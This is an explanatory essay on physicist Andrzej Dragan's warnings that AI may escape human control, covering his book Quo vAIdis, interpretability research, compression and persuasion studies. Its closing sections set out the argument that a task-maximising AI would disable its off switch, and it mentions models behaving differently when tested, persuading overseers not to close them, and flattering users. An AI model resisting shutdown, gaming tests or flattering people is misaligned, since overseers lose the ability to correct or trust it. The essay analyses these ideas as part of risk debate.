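# Andrzej Dragan's warnings about loss of control and existential risk from AI

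## Who is Andrzej Dragan, and where do the warnings appear?

Andrzej Dragan is a Polish theoretical physicist, a professor at the University of Warsaw and one of the best-known popularisers of science in Poland. In recent years he has also spoken publicly about artificial intelligence on stage, on television and in long recorded conversations. The Kraków publisher Wydawnictwo Otwarte released his book *Quo vAIdis* (a play on the Latin *quo vadis*, "where are you going?") in October 2025. He argues that people are building systems they do not understand and may not be able to control.

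Dragan's background is in physics, not AI research. He works on relativistic quantum information, which is roughly the study of how quantum effects such as entanglement (a correlation between particles that classical physics cannot reproduce) appear to observers who are accelerating or near a black hole. He has worked at the University of Warsaw since 2006, during which time he has also held research posts at Imperial College London and the University of Nottingham, and he is a visiting professor at the National University of Singapore. He has written more than 50 papers, according to *Andrzej Dragan*, a 2024 speaker page from the Women in Tech Summit, a technology conference in Warsaw.

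One line of this work, on observers who move faster than light, is openly disputed. Such observers would live with three dimensions of time and one of space, and according to a University of Warsaw press release, admitting them leads to no logical contradiction. In *Three time dimensions, one space dimension* (2022), a version of the announcement on the news site Phys.org, Dragan suggests that faster-than-light phenomena may even play a key role in the Higgs mechanism, the process by which elementary particles get their mass. In June 2026, in a public question session titled *AMA Andrzej Dragan zapraszam do zadawania pytań*, a reader asked him whether anyone had yet shown the work to be worthless. Dragan counted five papers by then and four or five critical comments on the earliest, from 2020. He wrote that none of the criticisms had convinced him and his co-authors, and he called the dispute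 healthy. His response suggests that he is comfortable holding a minority position when criticized, though the dispute has no bearing on whether he is right about AI.

His popular reputation rests largely on *Kwantechizm* (2019), a book on relativity and quantum mechanics subtitled "or a cage for people". The cage refers to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments, in which rats learned to press a lever for food and took no interest in the box around them. Dragan suggests that people treat the physical world in much the same way. In *Pułapka na ludzi myślących* ("A trap for thinking people", 2021), the philosopher Michał Borek praised the physics as reliable and vividly told, but listed serious historical errors concerning the Galileo affair, quotations from Einstein, and stories about Gauss and Faraday. Borek, who writes from a pontifical university, also objects to Dragan's hostility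 to religion and philosophy, so part of the disagreement is about worldview. The historical errors are a separate problem, and an awkward one because Dragan tells readers not to repeat what they have not checked.

Dragan is also a composer, a filmmaker and a photographer with his own portrait style, according to the Copernicus Festival's *Andrzej Dragan* page.

### What is in *Quo vAIdis*

The computer scientist Janusz Zalewski gives the fullest account of the book's contents in his December 2025 review for the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI), published in its *Lektury obowiązkowe* ("Required reading"). In the preface, Dragan asks whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence. The opening chapter describes a program from his youth that behaved in a clever way its author had not thought of. The book then describes games with ChatGPT, including ways people could trick it.

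The tricks lead to a dispute over whether chatbots understand language. Critics have called them "stochastic parrots" that string together likely words without understanding them. If that description is right, a chatbot should fail on problems whose answers do not appear in its training text. Dragan uses experiments to argue that the quality of these systems depends heavily on how well they recognise analogies, which lets them handle problems that do not appear in the same form in their training text. He then turns to learning without a teacher and to compression, which means describing data in fewer symbols by finding regularities in it.

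The second part of the book explains neural networks, and most of Dragan's later claims depend on this material. Piotr Durka, who works in the same faculty as Dragan, gives a useful first example in *Sztuczne inteligencje i biologiczne mózgi* (2025). Each of a bank's past borrowers is a dot on a chart, green for those who repaid and red for those who did not. A formula finds the line that best divides the green dots from the red, and the bank judges a new applicant by which side of the line they fall on.

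Suppose the chart shows income *x* and existing debt *y*. The line is the set of points where *ax* + *by* + *c* = 0, and the verdict depends on whether that sum is positive or negative for the new applicant. The three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are the parameters. The computer works out their values from the past cases, without a programmer choosing them, and this process of adjustment is called training.

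A straight line can't separate the two groups of dots when they interlock. A neural network handles this by computing many such sums at once. It puts each result through a simple bend, for instance by replacing every negative result with zero, and feeds the outputs into another layer of sums. Without the bend, the sums of sums would add up to one big sum, and the boundary would be a straight line again. With enough sums and bends, the boundary can take almost any shape. The bank's line has three parameters, while large AI models have billions or more.

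Zalewski lists the stages by which Dragan then gets from a simple network to a chatbot:

- Backpropagation is the method that makes training practical. It calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce the network's error. The computer then nudges all the parameters accordingly and repeats the whole thing a very large number of times.
- Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, apply one small set of parameters to every patch of a picture, so that a cat in the corner triggers the same sums as a cat in the middle.
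- Recurrent networks read a text one piece at a time and carry forward a running summary of what came before.
- Autoregressive models produce a text one piece at a time, each new piece depending on those already there.
- The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, drops the running summary. It compares pieces of text directly with one another, however far apart they stand, and works out which ones matter for the next step.

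A large language model is a neural network, today usually a transformer, trained to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind that have been trained further to make them useful in conversation. Engineers write the training procedure and choose the data, but the training itself sets the parameters, which are billions of numbers with no accompanying explanation of what each one is for.

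Zalewski writes that Dragan wants all this to persuade the reader that the models of 2025 do far more than shuffle statistics. Zalewski was ready to dislike the book because he had just watched a television interview in which, as he tells it, Dragan made pretentious pronouncements to an adoring host and kept holding an illegible black cover up to the camera. He concluded that not everyone who speaks loudly, quickly and with supreme confidence is right. But he changed his mind about the book after a few pages. He says he has read a great many books of this kind, and he found the explanations unprecedented in their precision and the book "a real pearl".

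Zalewski's one hard criticism is that Dragan gives no references. He writes that he would immediately throw out a student who brought him a draft like that, whatever it contained. When Dragan cites an experiment as evidence that a model can reason, readers cannot easily look up which model it was, how many attempts it made or whether anyone has repeated the result. Borek, a reviewer from a quite different background, made a similar complaint about how Dragan handles sources in *Kwantechizm*. Both reviewers admired how he explains things.

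Zalewski's review of *Quo vAIdis* does not mention catastrophe, extinction or loss of control, and it makes the book sound like a lively textbook.

### Interviews, lectures and public sessions

The warnings, then, need looking for in Dragan's appearances as well as in the book. The main ones with some record of date and subject are these:

- Winter 2023–24, probably: a debate with the novelist Jacek Dukaj on the video channel mk_thisisit, under the title "The End of Man". The recording carries no firm date. The speakers treated the American and British approvals of a gene therapy for sickle cell disease as recent news, and regulators granted those in late 2023. TubeGraph, a site with machine-made summaries of videos, has Dragan and Dukaj disagreeing about what intelligence is and discussing whether artificial minds will replace humanity.
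- 2024: a keynote at the Women in Tech Summit in Warsaw. The organisers later recalled Dragan's ideas on quantum mechanics and relativity from that time, so AI may not have been the main subject.
- 2024: a lecture at the Futurist of the Year congress, along with an interview on AI, education and theoretical physics, which appears on the Nicolaus Copernicus Superior School's *Prof. Andrzej Dragan* page under the title "Between Truth and Ignorance".
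- Late 2025: the television interview that irritated Zalewski, who names neither the channel nor the day.
- 24 June 2026: an open question session on Wykop, a Polish site where users share and discuss links.
- 2026, undated: the announcement of another keynote at the Women in Tech Summit, this time with AI at the centre.

This record varies in quality. A machine summary can attribute a remark to the wrong speaker or present a joke as a serious claim, so the summary of the debate with Dukaj is better evidence of the topics Dragan discussed than of his exact words.

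In a post accompanying his Wykop session, published about 4 June 2026 on the site's *andrzejdragan* profile, Dragan wrote that for some time he had been doing what he could to limit his presence in public life, but would gladly make an exception for Wykop's users. When a user in the session wished him further success in popularising science, he thanked them and said he was leaving that to colleagues, having already talked more than enough. The exchanges that users rated highest in the first hour included questions about the faster-than-light papers, his earnings and his current projects. He said he was learning a piece of physics he had so far managed to avoid, had just finished a paper with a student on detecting entanglement across a black hole's horizon, and had started on an album of his old portraits. None of those answers touched on AI. The dates of Dragan's remarks matter because when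 someone speaks less in public, their older statements keep circulating as their latest word, and two years is a long time in this field.

### An alarmist?

The Women in Tech Summit invited Dragan to speak in 2026. In *Always the provocateur, prof. Dragan uncompromisingly tears down our illusions*, its organisers write that he "doesn't moralize or feed our everyday fears" and offers a sobering overview instead. They credit him with pointing out a "chilling paradox", that humanity has built advanced AI without understanding how it works, and with warning that algorithms already understand human psychology better than people do and use social media to manipulate them. He can still easily come across as an alarmist, since he has debated "The End of Man" on camera and, by Zalewski's account, talks with total assurance.

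This is publicity for a keynote, and a promise to unsettle the audience without frightening it sells tickets, so it is weak evidence about the book. Still, the two descriptions can both be accurate, because a person can expect something bad without campaigning against it. If TubeGraph's account of the debate with Dukaj is right, Dragan called himself "irresponsible" and said he was driven by curiosity about physics, not the good of humanity. Most people who raise an alarm want somebody to act on it, but it is much less clear that Dragan does.

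Part of the confusion also comes from using the word "danger" for two different outcomes. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The Polish press has begun to separate them. Czarnecka (2026) interviewed the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski about AI for the weekly *Polityka* in September 2026. *Czy AI nas zabije?* asks in its headline whether AI will kill us, then names a greater risk, that it slips out of control and does us some harm.

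Loss of control and existential catastrophe can each happen without the other. A computer worm is beyond its creator's control and can do expensive damage for years without threatening the species. An AI system that copied itself onto servers its owners could not reach might be a problem of that size or a vastly bigger one, depending on its abilities and goals. Conversely, an AI that obeyed perfectly and stayed under human control could help a government or a small group build a weapon capable of killing almost everyone.

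The distinction between loss of control and existential catastrophe makes a large difference to risk estimates. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that people lose control of advanced AI, and a 20% chance that such a loss would end in extinction or permanent collapse. Their estimate of existential risk from loss of control is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A second person who agrees about the 50% but considers the disaster nearly certain once control is lost would put that risk at almost 50%. In a television interview, both would say that AI is likely to escape our control.

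## Why does Dragan say that nobody understands how neural networks work?

The Women in Tech Summit organisers paraphrase Dragan as claiming that humanity has learned to create advanced AI without understanding how it works.

People mostly don't know what a neural network's trained parameters represent. Taken literally, Dragan's claim sounds wrong, because engineers wrote the training procedure and can explain every step of it, and a computer can print out each multiplication and addition that led to an answer. But if a chatbot advises someone to see a doctor, the printout will contain billions of sums, and nothing in it marks which of them dealt with the symptoms and which with the tone of the reply.

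The computer scientist Jakub Tomczak made a similar distinction in June 2023 in *The future of AI*, an interview for Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. He described the mechanism as "essentially just matrix multiplication", meaning large batches of weighted sums, from which networks pick up correlations and then correlations between correlations. People still call these models black boxes because nobody knows exactly how they arrive at certain answers.

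Many others agree with Dragan on this narrower reading. The economist Growiec (2025), in *Najlepszy z możliwych światów* ("The best of all possible worlds"), writes that experts agree that nobody understands what exactly happens inside modern networks. He then adds that nobody can control those processes either, which is a further claim and needs its own argument. ZME Science's *We don't know how AI works* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as finding it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Amodei has some reason to stress this problem because Anthropic researches it, but it is also an awkward thing for a company to admit about its own product.

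### The program that surprised its author

The program from Dragan's youth, in the first chapter of *Quo vAIdis*, is a much older example. In a passage quoted in Zalewski's review for PTI, Dragan writes that it "learned" (his quotation marks) by evolution a clever behaviour that had not occurred to him. Zalewski doesn't say what the behaviour was. Dragan mentioned in his 2026 question session that before 2000 he had been active on the Amiga demoscene, a hobby community that made computers produce showpiece graphics and music, but he did not connect this to the program.

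Evolutionary programs of this kind usually make many variants of something, score each one, copy the best with small random changes, and repeat. The programmer writes the scoring and copying rules, and the behaviour emerges from the repetition. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims used this method to breed simulated creatures to move fast. Some of the winners were tall, stiff towers that gained speed by falling over.

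So someone can know every line of a program and still fail to foresee what it will do. The same is true of neural networks, where engineers write a procedure and get behaviour they did not write. But the story doesn't fully support Dragan's claim that nobody understands how these networks work, because someone surprised by a program can still come to understand it. Sims could watch a tower topple and see at once why it had scored well. The author of a small program can stop it, look at what evolved and work out how it functions.

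The summit's organisers offer a comparison with the same weakness. They point out that programmers who may not know how to play chess can build programs that defeat grandmasters. But a traditional chess program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by rules that somebody wrote down, so a programmer who would lose to it can still list the lines it examined and the score it gave each one. Newer programs that learn their scoring from games are a better example for Dragan, because their scoring rule is in the parameters of a neural network.

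### A network small enough to read

It helps to look at a network that people do understand completely. This one has two inputs, *x1* and *x2*, each of which is 0 or 1. Each unit adds up a weighted sum and applies a step function, which gives 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. There are three units:

- *h1* = step(*x1* + *x2* − 0.5)
- *h2* = step(*x1* + *x2* − 1.5)
- output = step(*h1* − *h2* − 0.5)

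With two multipliers and one constant per unit, that makes nine parameters. Only four inputs are possible, so it is easy to run them all:

| *x1* | *x2* | *h1* | *h2* | *h1* − *h2* − 0.5 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The network computes "one or the other but not both", and it is clear how. The unit *h1* gives 1 when at least one input is 1, and *h2* gives 1 only when both are. The output unit gives 1 when *h1* is 1 and *h2* is 0.

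A single unit could not do this. Suppose it computed step(*ax1* + *bx2* + *c*). It needs *c* ≤ 0 to give 0 when both inputs are 0, and it needs *a* + *c* > 0 and *b* + *c* > 0 to give 1 when exactly one input is 1. Adding the last two inequalities gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0, so *a* + *b* + *c* is greater than −*c*, which is at least 0. The unit would then give 1 when both inputs are 1, when it should give 0. This is the smallest case of the problem with the interlocking dots on the bank's chart.

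Now suppose that training had set the nine numbers. It might just as well have produced a different network:

- *h1* = step(*x1* − *x2* − 0.5)
- *h2* = step(*x2* − *x1* − 0.5)
- output = step(*h1* + *h2* − 0.5)

Here *h1* means "the first but not the second", *h2* means "the second but not the first", and the output unit turns on if either is on. No unit means "both" now, but this network gives the same answers as the previous one on all four inputs, so you can't tell from the answers which network is running.

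That is harmless as long as someone has tried every input. A tester who skipped the case where both inputs are 1 could not have told either network from a single unit that computes "at least one", which gives the same output for the other three inputs and the wrong output for the fourth. Dean Pomerleau met this problem around 1991 at Carnegie Mellon University. He had trained a small network to steer a vehicle using recordings of his own driving, and it did well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved. After many tests, he worked out that the network had been steering by the grass at the side of the road, and the bridge had none.

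Even a network that reads handwritten digits, a standard exercise, has too many possible inputs to test them all. Durka describes how, around the turn of the century, these networks grew from a few hundred parameters to as many as a million, with error rates of fractions of a percent. They trained on 60,000 pictures, each 28 dots by 28. Even if every dot were pure black or white, there would be 2 to the power of 784 possible pictures, a number with 237 digits.

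Reading the parameters instead doesn't work well either. At one second per parameter, a million would take about twelve days, and Durka says a million is very few by today's standards. A billion would take 32 years, and large models have many billions. The bigger problem is that the parts of a large network rarely have one role each. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a single idea is spread over many units. Someone who read a billion parameters could therefore probably give few of them a simple label like "at least one".

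### How much researchers have recovered

Interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained network do. An older Scientific American article compares it to neuroscience and quotes Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at the particle-physics laboratory CERN, who was not satisfied with a program that only tells cats from dogs. He said a scientist wants to be able to say what the difference is. That seems like a fair but high standard for a physicist's claim about understanding.

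The best-known attempt to explain how a commercial language model works internally is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a stand-in for parts of the model, built so that each of its units would tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Then they traced how these units affected one another as the model answered a particular prompt. They checked each tracing by switching units off or swapping them and seeing whether the answer changed as predicted.

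Some of the results closely resemble the three-unit network. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated units for Texas, which pushed it towards "Austin". When the researchers swapped in the units for California, the answer became "Sacramento". For 36 + 59, one path in the model roughly estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

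The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Even in those, the tracing captured only a fraction of what the model computed. A person needed a few hours to make sense of the tracing for a prompt a few dozen words long. In a companion paper on the method, the best stand-in for a smaller test model chose the same next piece of text as that model about half the time.

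OpenAI researchers tried a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025. They trained small models with most of the parameters forced to zero, which leaves fewer connections to untangle. One model had to close quoted text with the correct mark, single or double. The researchers found one part that detected any quotation mark, another that detected which kind it was, and a later step that copied the kind to the end of the text. This is close to a full explanation of one small skill. But they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and the models people use are far larger.

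Both sets of results support the claim that researchers can partly explain some of a model's answers but cannot explain a whole model. They count against the stronger claim that nobody understands anything about how these systems work. The figures are from 2025, and the models have changed since. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

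Przemysław Biecek, who directs the Centre for Credible Artificial Intelligence at Warsaw University of Technology, put it more starkly in Science in Poland's *AI ‘hacks our thinking system' to appear correct, warns expert* (2025). He said of functions with billions of parameters that "we do not even have the tools to analyse them". This was about right for whole models but too strong if taken literally, because by October 2025 Anthropic's tracing was such a tool and had produced some results.

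Biecek agrees that understanding of AI has lagged behind its development, although he doesn't share Dragan's high opinion of what these models can do. He told Science in Poland that they lack any real understanding of the world, and recalled a model that was asked how many strawberries there are in the letter "r" and answered three. It is therefore possible to accept this part of Dragan's case without accepting his view of machine intelligence.

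### Medicines and other people's minds

People safely rely on many things they don't understand, so not knowing how something works isn't enough to make it dangerous. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and researchers still argue about how general anaesthetics remove consciousness. Parents hire babysitters even though nobody can read another person's brain.

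A partial explanation is also often all people need. Someone refused a loan may only want to know what would change the decision. The bank can rerun its program with one fewer credit card listed for the applicant and see whether the result changes, even if nobody knows what the program's parameters represent.

I think the objection succeeds against a crude version of Dragan's claim. The best reply is that people trust aspirin because of a different kind of evidence, much of which is missing for AI. Trials tested the drug on people much like those who take it and measured the outcomes, and the molecule has stayed the same. People use a language model in ways that nobody tried beforehand, and its maker may replace it within months. Some of AI's effects are also hard to measure. According to Science in Poland, Biecek says that there are good measures of success for spotting a tumour on an X-ray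 but not for something like discrimination, and that without a good measure nobody can guarantee that a system is fair.

Aspirin also differs from a language model in that nobody is trying to exploit its weaknesses. In Science in Poland's *Even intelligent machines can be manipulated puppets*, an expert named Kasprzyk, discussing AI in warfare, warns that large models may have weaknesses their owners can't see because nobody fully understands them. An enemy can't see them at first either, but has a reason to look for them. A language model, unlike a pill, might also behave differently in a test if something in the text reveals that it is being tested. Good test results might then not show how it behaves elsewhere, like the three inputs on which "at least one" looks correct.

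The comparison with other minds is harder to answer. People predict one another partly by assuming that others work roughly as they do, and by asking them. Both methods are less reliable with a language model. The model's account of how it added 36 and 59 was what a schoolchild would say, but it did not match what the researchers found inside the model. People misreport their own reasoning too, so this is a difference of degree. But people have long experience of how other people go wrong, and a babysitter can't work in many houses at once, as a language model can.

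## Why does Dragan think AI could outgrow human control?

A babysitter whose mind nobody can read is still one person with ordinary abilities. Dragan's claim that nobody understands AI becomes more worrying alongside his claims about what AI can do. The best accounts of those are Zalewski's review for PTI and the text by the organisers of the Women in Tech Summit. Together they suggest an argument like this:

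1. AI systems are truly intelligent. By Zalewski's account, *Quo vAIdis* argues for this.
2. They can surpass the people who make them. The organisers give the example of chess, and describe AI systems as "rapidly outsmarting their own creators".
3. They can influence people. The organisers say that Dragan warns about manipulation through social media.
4. Nobody understands how they work. The organisers credit Dragan with this claim too.
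5. So people may lose control of them.

Neither Zalewski nor the organisers report that Dragan stated step 5 or explained why a capable system would act against people. Readers have to supply both themselves, and the explanation is much harder to supply.

### Are language models more than parrots?

Dragan bases his case for step 1 on analogy and compression. Recognising an analogy means noticing that a new problem has the same structure as a familiar one. For example, someone who can work out how long two taps take to fill a bath can use the same method to work out how long two painters take to paint a wall. A "stochastic parrot" would need to have seen the painter problem before to solve it.

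Durka presents the critics' side by contrasting a student who has only read a book of exercises with the answers and a student who has tried to solve some. He cites a 2024 paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, who found signs that language models were like the first student. The models did clearly worse when the researchers changed the names and numbers in standard maths problems. This counts against Dragan's view, since the original and altered problems are very closely analogous. But Durka notes that the paper came out just before OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

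A list of numbers can be compressed by replacing it with a rule that generates it. The squares of 1 to 100 (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 10,000) take 457 characters to write out with a comma between each, while the rule "n×n for n = 1 to 100" takes 20. Going up to 1,000 adds one character to the rule but lengthens the list to 6,542. The rule also gives terms beyond the end of the list, such as 101 × 101 = 10,201.

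Many other rules fit the same hundred numbers, such as *n*² + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − 100). For every *n* from 1 to 100, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the rule gives the right square. At 101 the product is 100 × 99 × … × 1, a number with 158 digits. So a rule can fit all the data and still make an absurd prediction. Choosing the shortest rule gives 10,201, and in this sense compression resembles understanding.

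The organisers of the Women in Tech Summit write that Dragan draws on the Hutter Prize for this idea. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched the prize in 2006 for programs that compress a fixed sample of English Wikipedia without losing any text. The sample is now one gigabyte. Judges count the combined size of the compressed file and the program that unpacks it, because a contestant could otherwise hide the text inside the program. By 2024 the record was about 111 megabytes, a ninth of the original size.

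Hutter reasons that knowledge saves space. A program that can predict how "Warsaw is the capital of" continues needs very little storage for "Poland". More exactly, if a program gives probability *p* to the piece of text that comes next, an ideal code can store that piece in −log₂ *p* bits. A piece with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a piece with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a language model to predict text means reducing the total number of bits, so it also trains the model to compress text.

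Some evidence suggests that the regularities these models find are quite general. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs. It reduced them to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the standard image format PNG. But those figures exclude the size of the model itself. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, or about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it would have no chance under Hutter's rules.

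There is also a more basic problem: compression is probably one ingredient of intelligence and a poor measure of the whole. An ordinary zip program compresses text far better than a person can, and a person can understand a novel without being able to recite a page of it.

Dragan's own example, according to Zalewski, is Copernicus, who used the same observations as earlier astronomers but described the planets' motion much more simply. In the older, Earth-centred system, every planet had a circular motion synchronized with the Sun, for no apparent reason. Copernicus explained all of these as effects of the Earth's own motion. His theory also let astronomers calculate the size of Venus's orbit relative to the Earth's. Venus never appears much more than 46 degrees from the Sun, and if it circles the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, the sine of that angle gives the ratio, about 0.72. Copernicus's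 system was less simple than the example suggests, because he insisted on circles and needed many small extra ones to match the observations. Much of the simplification came with Kepler's ellipses in 1609.

A sceptic can reply that a system with real understanding would not make the mistakes that AI makes. In *Czterej jeźdźcy AI-pokalipsy* ("The four horsemen of the AI-pocalypse", 2026), Biecek collected examples from a poll he ran on the most spectacular AI blunder of 2025. The two cases with the most votes involved invented sources. A Polish road company, asked to justify its low bid for a contract worth 15.5 million złoty, submitted 280 pages written with AI. A competitor found that some of the tax rulings cited in them did not exist, and the company was excluded from the tender. The consulting firm Deloitte returned part of its fee to the Australian government after a 237-page report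 turned out to cite academic papers that did not exist. According to Biecek, language models have no concepts, so they fill gaps with whatever fits, without knowing that they are making things up.

A poll like this can't show how often AI fails, since people vote for the most memorable cases and nobody counts the successes. The invented rulings also fit the compression view better than they seem to. The style of a tax ruling follows rules that a model can learn from examples, but case numbers and dates mostly don't, so the model would have to store them one by one. A model that has learned the style but not stored these details will produce a ruling that looks right but doesn't exist.

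By late 2026 it was clear that language models could do more than repeat what they had read. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and the models had to write full proofs within the pupils' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. Contest problems often reuse familiar tricks, but solving them still requires recognising which trick fits, which is the skill with analogies that Dragan emphasises.

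Dragan seems right about step 1, at least if intelligence means solving new and difficult problems. Biecek's cases are better evidence about reliability than about intelligence, and they give little reassurance about control, because a system that can solve hard problems but sometimes makes things up could do a lot of damage by mistake.

### From the chessboard to the world

The chess example in step 2 shows that a program's ability doesn't have to come from its programmers. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in 2017, shows this more clearly than the older programs because the researchers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. It played tens of millions of games against itself, and within four hours it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest.

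Chess is unusually well suited to this kind of training because the rules never change, both players can see the whole board, a practice game uses few resources and the result is clear. A candidate for mayor can't run the same campaign forty million times to find out what works, so superiority at chess is weak evidence that AI will surpass people at everything. But some important kinds of work resemble chess. A computer can check a formal proof line by line or test a piece of software, so an AI system can practise writing both with quick, clear feedback. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system that practised on formal proofs in this way, solved three of the six Olympiad problems in 2024.

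Even within a game, a superhuman program can have surprising weaknesses. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for them in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Amateurs could beat their program, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, later learned its strategy and used it to beat a top Go program himself. People might keep control of a much stronger system by finding a similar weakness. But the researchers could play KataGo until something worked, and people who are losing control of an AI system may not get a second try.

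The bigger problem with the chess example is that a program can be better than people at something and still be under their control. A chess program may beat its programmer every time, but it can only make moves on the board, and the programmer can still close it. The example would be more worrying if the program could also act outside the game, for instance by persuading the programmer not to close it.

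### Algorithms that steer people

Durka offers some support for Dragan's reported claim that algorithms understand human psychology better than people do. He cites work by Michał Kosiński, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, who in 2013 predicted personal traits from people's Facebook likes. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. That is impressive, but predicting a person's traits is much easier than changing their mind. Durka also makes the much bigger claim that targeting people's individual fears gives almost unlimited power to shape opinion. He is more careful about the most famous example, and calls the influence of the firm Cambridge Analytica on the Brexit vote and American elections "alleged".

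In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 received a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as they were. The human debaters were not trained persuaders, and the researchers measured only what people said they believed right after the debate.

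However, findings about debates may not apply to news feeds. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the effect of feeds in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). For three months around the 2020 American election, they replaced some Facebook users' algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the site, but their political attitudes did not change measurably.

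So the algorithm was good at holding people's attention, but the researchers found no sign that it changed their opinions, at least over a few months. An effect too small for such an experiment to detect could still matter in a close election. Karol Nawrocki won Poland's 2025 presidential election with 50.89% of the vote, so the result would have flipped if one voter in a hundred had switched from him to his opponent. The researchers also changed the feeds of individual users while most people around them kept the old feed, so they could not measure the algorithm's effect on a whole society.

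Durka thinks the effect has already been disastrous. Social media companies make money from the time people spend on their sites, and their algorithms learned to promote brutal and divisive posts because these hold attention best. In Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, he writes, Facebook's algorithms spread posts by Ashin Wirathu, an ultranationalist Buddhist monk who attacked the Muslim Rohingya minority, while the "boring" appeals of many other monks for compassion did not spread. Durka largely blames this hate speech for the ethnic cleansing and genocide that followed. Facebook's contribution is hard to determine, since Myanmar's army did much of the killing and hostility to the Rohingya was much older than Facebook.

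He uses this history against people who warn of an "AI apocalypse". He thinks audiences enjoy such prophecies because they are about the future and so seem harmless, and because there is no point in thinking hard about a machine that nobody could resist. Meanwhile, he argues, existing algorithms do real damage and their owners avoid responsibility. He adds that stories about superhuman AI bring in investment. Biecek similarly complains that investors describe risks to the gullible to push up share prices.

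Durka doesn't name Dragan, and his objection fits Dragan poorly because Dragan also warns about manipulation through social media. Some evidence also suggests that worrying about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments don't settle whether the same is true of governments, which have limited time and money. Even if Durka is right about attention, the danger could still be real.

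The social media example is also a weak argument for loss of control because the companies remained in charge. Facebook's engineers could have changed what the algorithm promoted at any time. Users and whole countries had little say in it, but that is a problem of some people having power over others. For step 3 to support step 5, an AI system would have to influence the people who can correct it or switch it off. Salvi and colleagues' result is more relevant to that than evidence about news feeds, because those people might be talking to the system directly. They would know that they were dealing with an AI, but most of the people who debated GPT-4 also guessed correctly that their opponent was an AI.

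### Why would a capable system act against people?

Even if steps 1 to 4 are all true, step 5 doesn't follow without a reason to expect AI to differ from human employees. A company's founder may hire people who are cleverer than she is, who can persuade her and whose brains nobody understands, yet she usually keeps control of the company. Most of her employees want things compatible with what she wants, such as a salary, and the law restrains the rest. Neither Zalewski nor the summit's organisers report Dragan supplying the missing reason by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, biological evolution or a more intelligent species.

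The usual argument, developed by other writers, is that an AI could resist human control without any malice, because people might stop it from completing its task. Durka retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that runs a paperclip factory with the sole goal of maximising production. The AI concludes that people can only get in the way, and turns them into paperclips. Durka classes this as science fiction, but a small calculation shows why some researchers take the idea behind it seriously. Suppose a system scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and will finish unless somebody switches it off first, which has a 10% chance of happening. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. The same reasoning applies to almost any task, even if nobody has given the system a wish to survive.

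The calculation assumes a system that plans ahead, pursues one score above everything else and can reach the switch. A chatbot that answers a question and stops may have none of these features. Developers can also train a system to accept being switched off, but it is harder to establish whether the training has worked. They choose what to reward, but what the system pursues depends on its parameters, which nobody can fully read. Step 4 of the argument matters most here. The founder can't read her employees' minds either, but she knows a great deal about what people generally want.

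Ordinary systems have already pursued the wrong goal. Durka points out that nobody at Facebook planned to set ethnic groups against one another, and that the algorithm was only maximising what made money. The paperclip story, which he dismisses, involves the same mechanism, but Facebook's system was much weaker and the result was real. Biecek describes a milder case involving chatbots. Developers commonly train them to give answers that people rate highly, and people like to hear that they are right. When the YouTuber Eddy Burback told ChatGPT that he had been the smartest baby in the world in 1996, it praised him, and it later backed his plan to recover his lost genius by eating baby food. OpenAI withdrew the most flattering version of the model. These cases show that training can produce goals nobody wanted, but neither system resisted correction.

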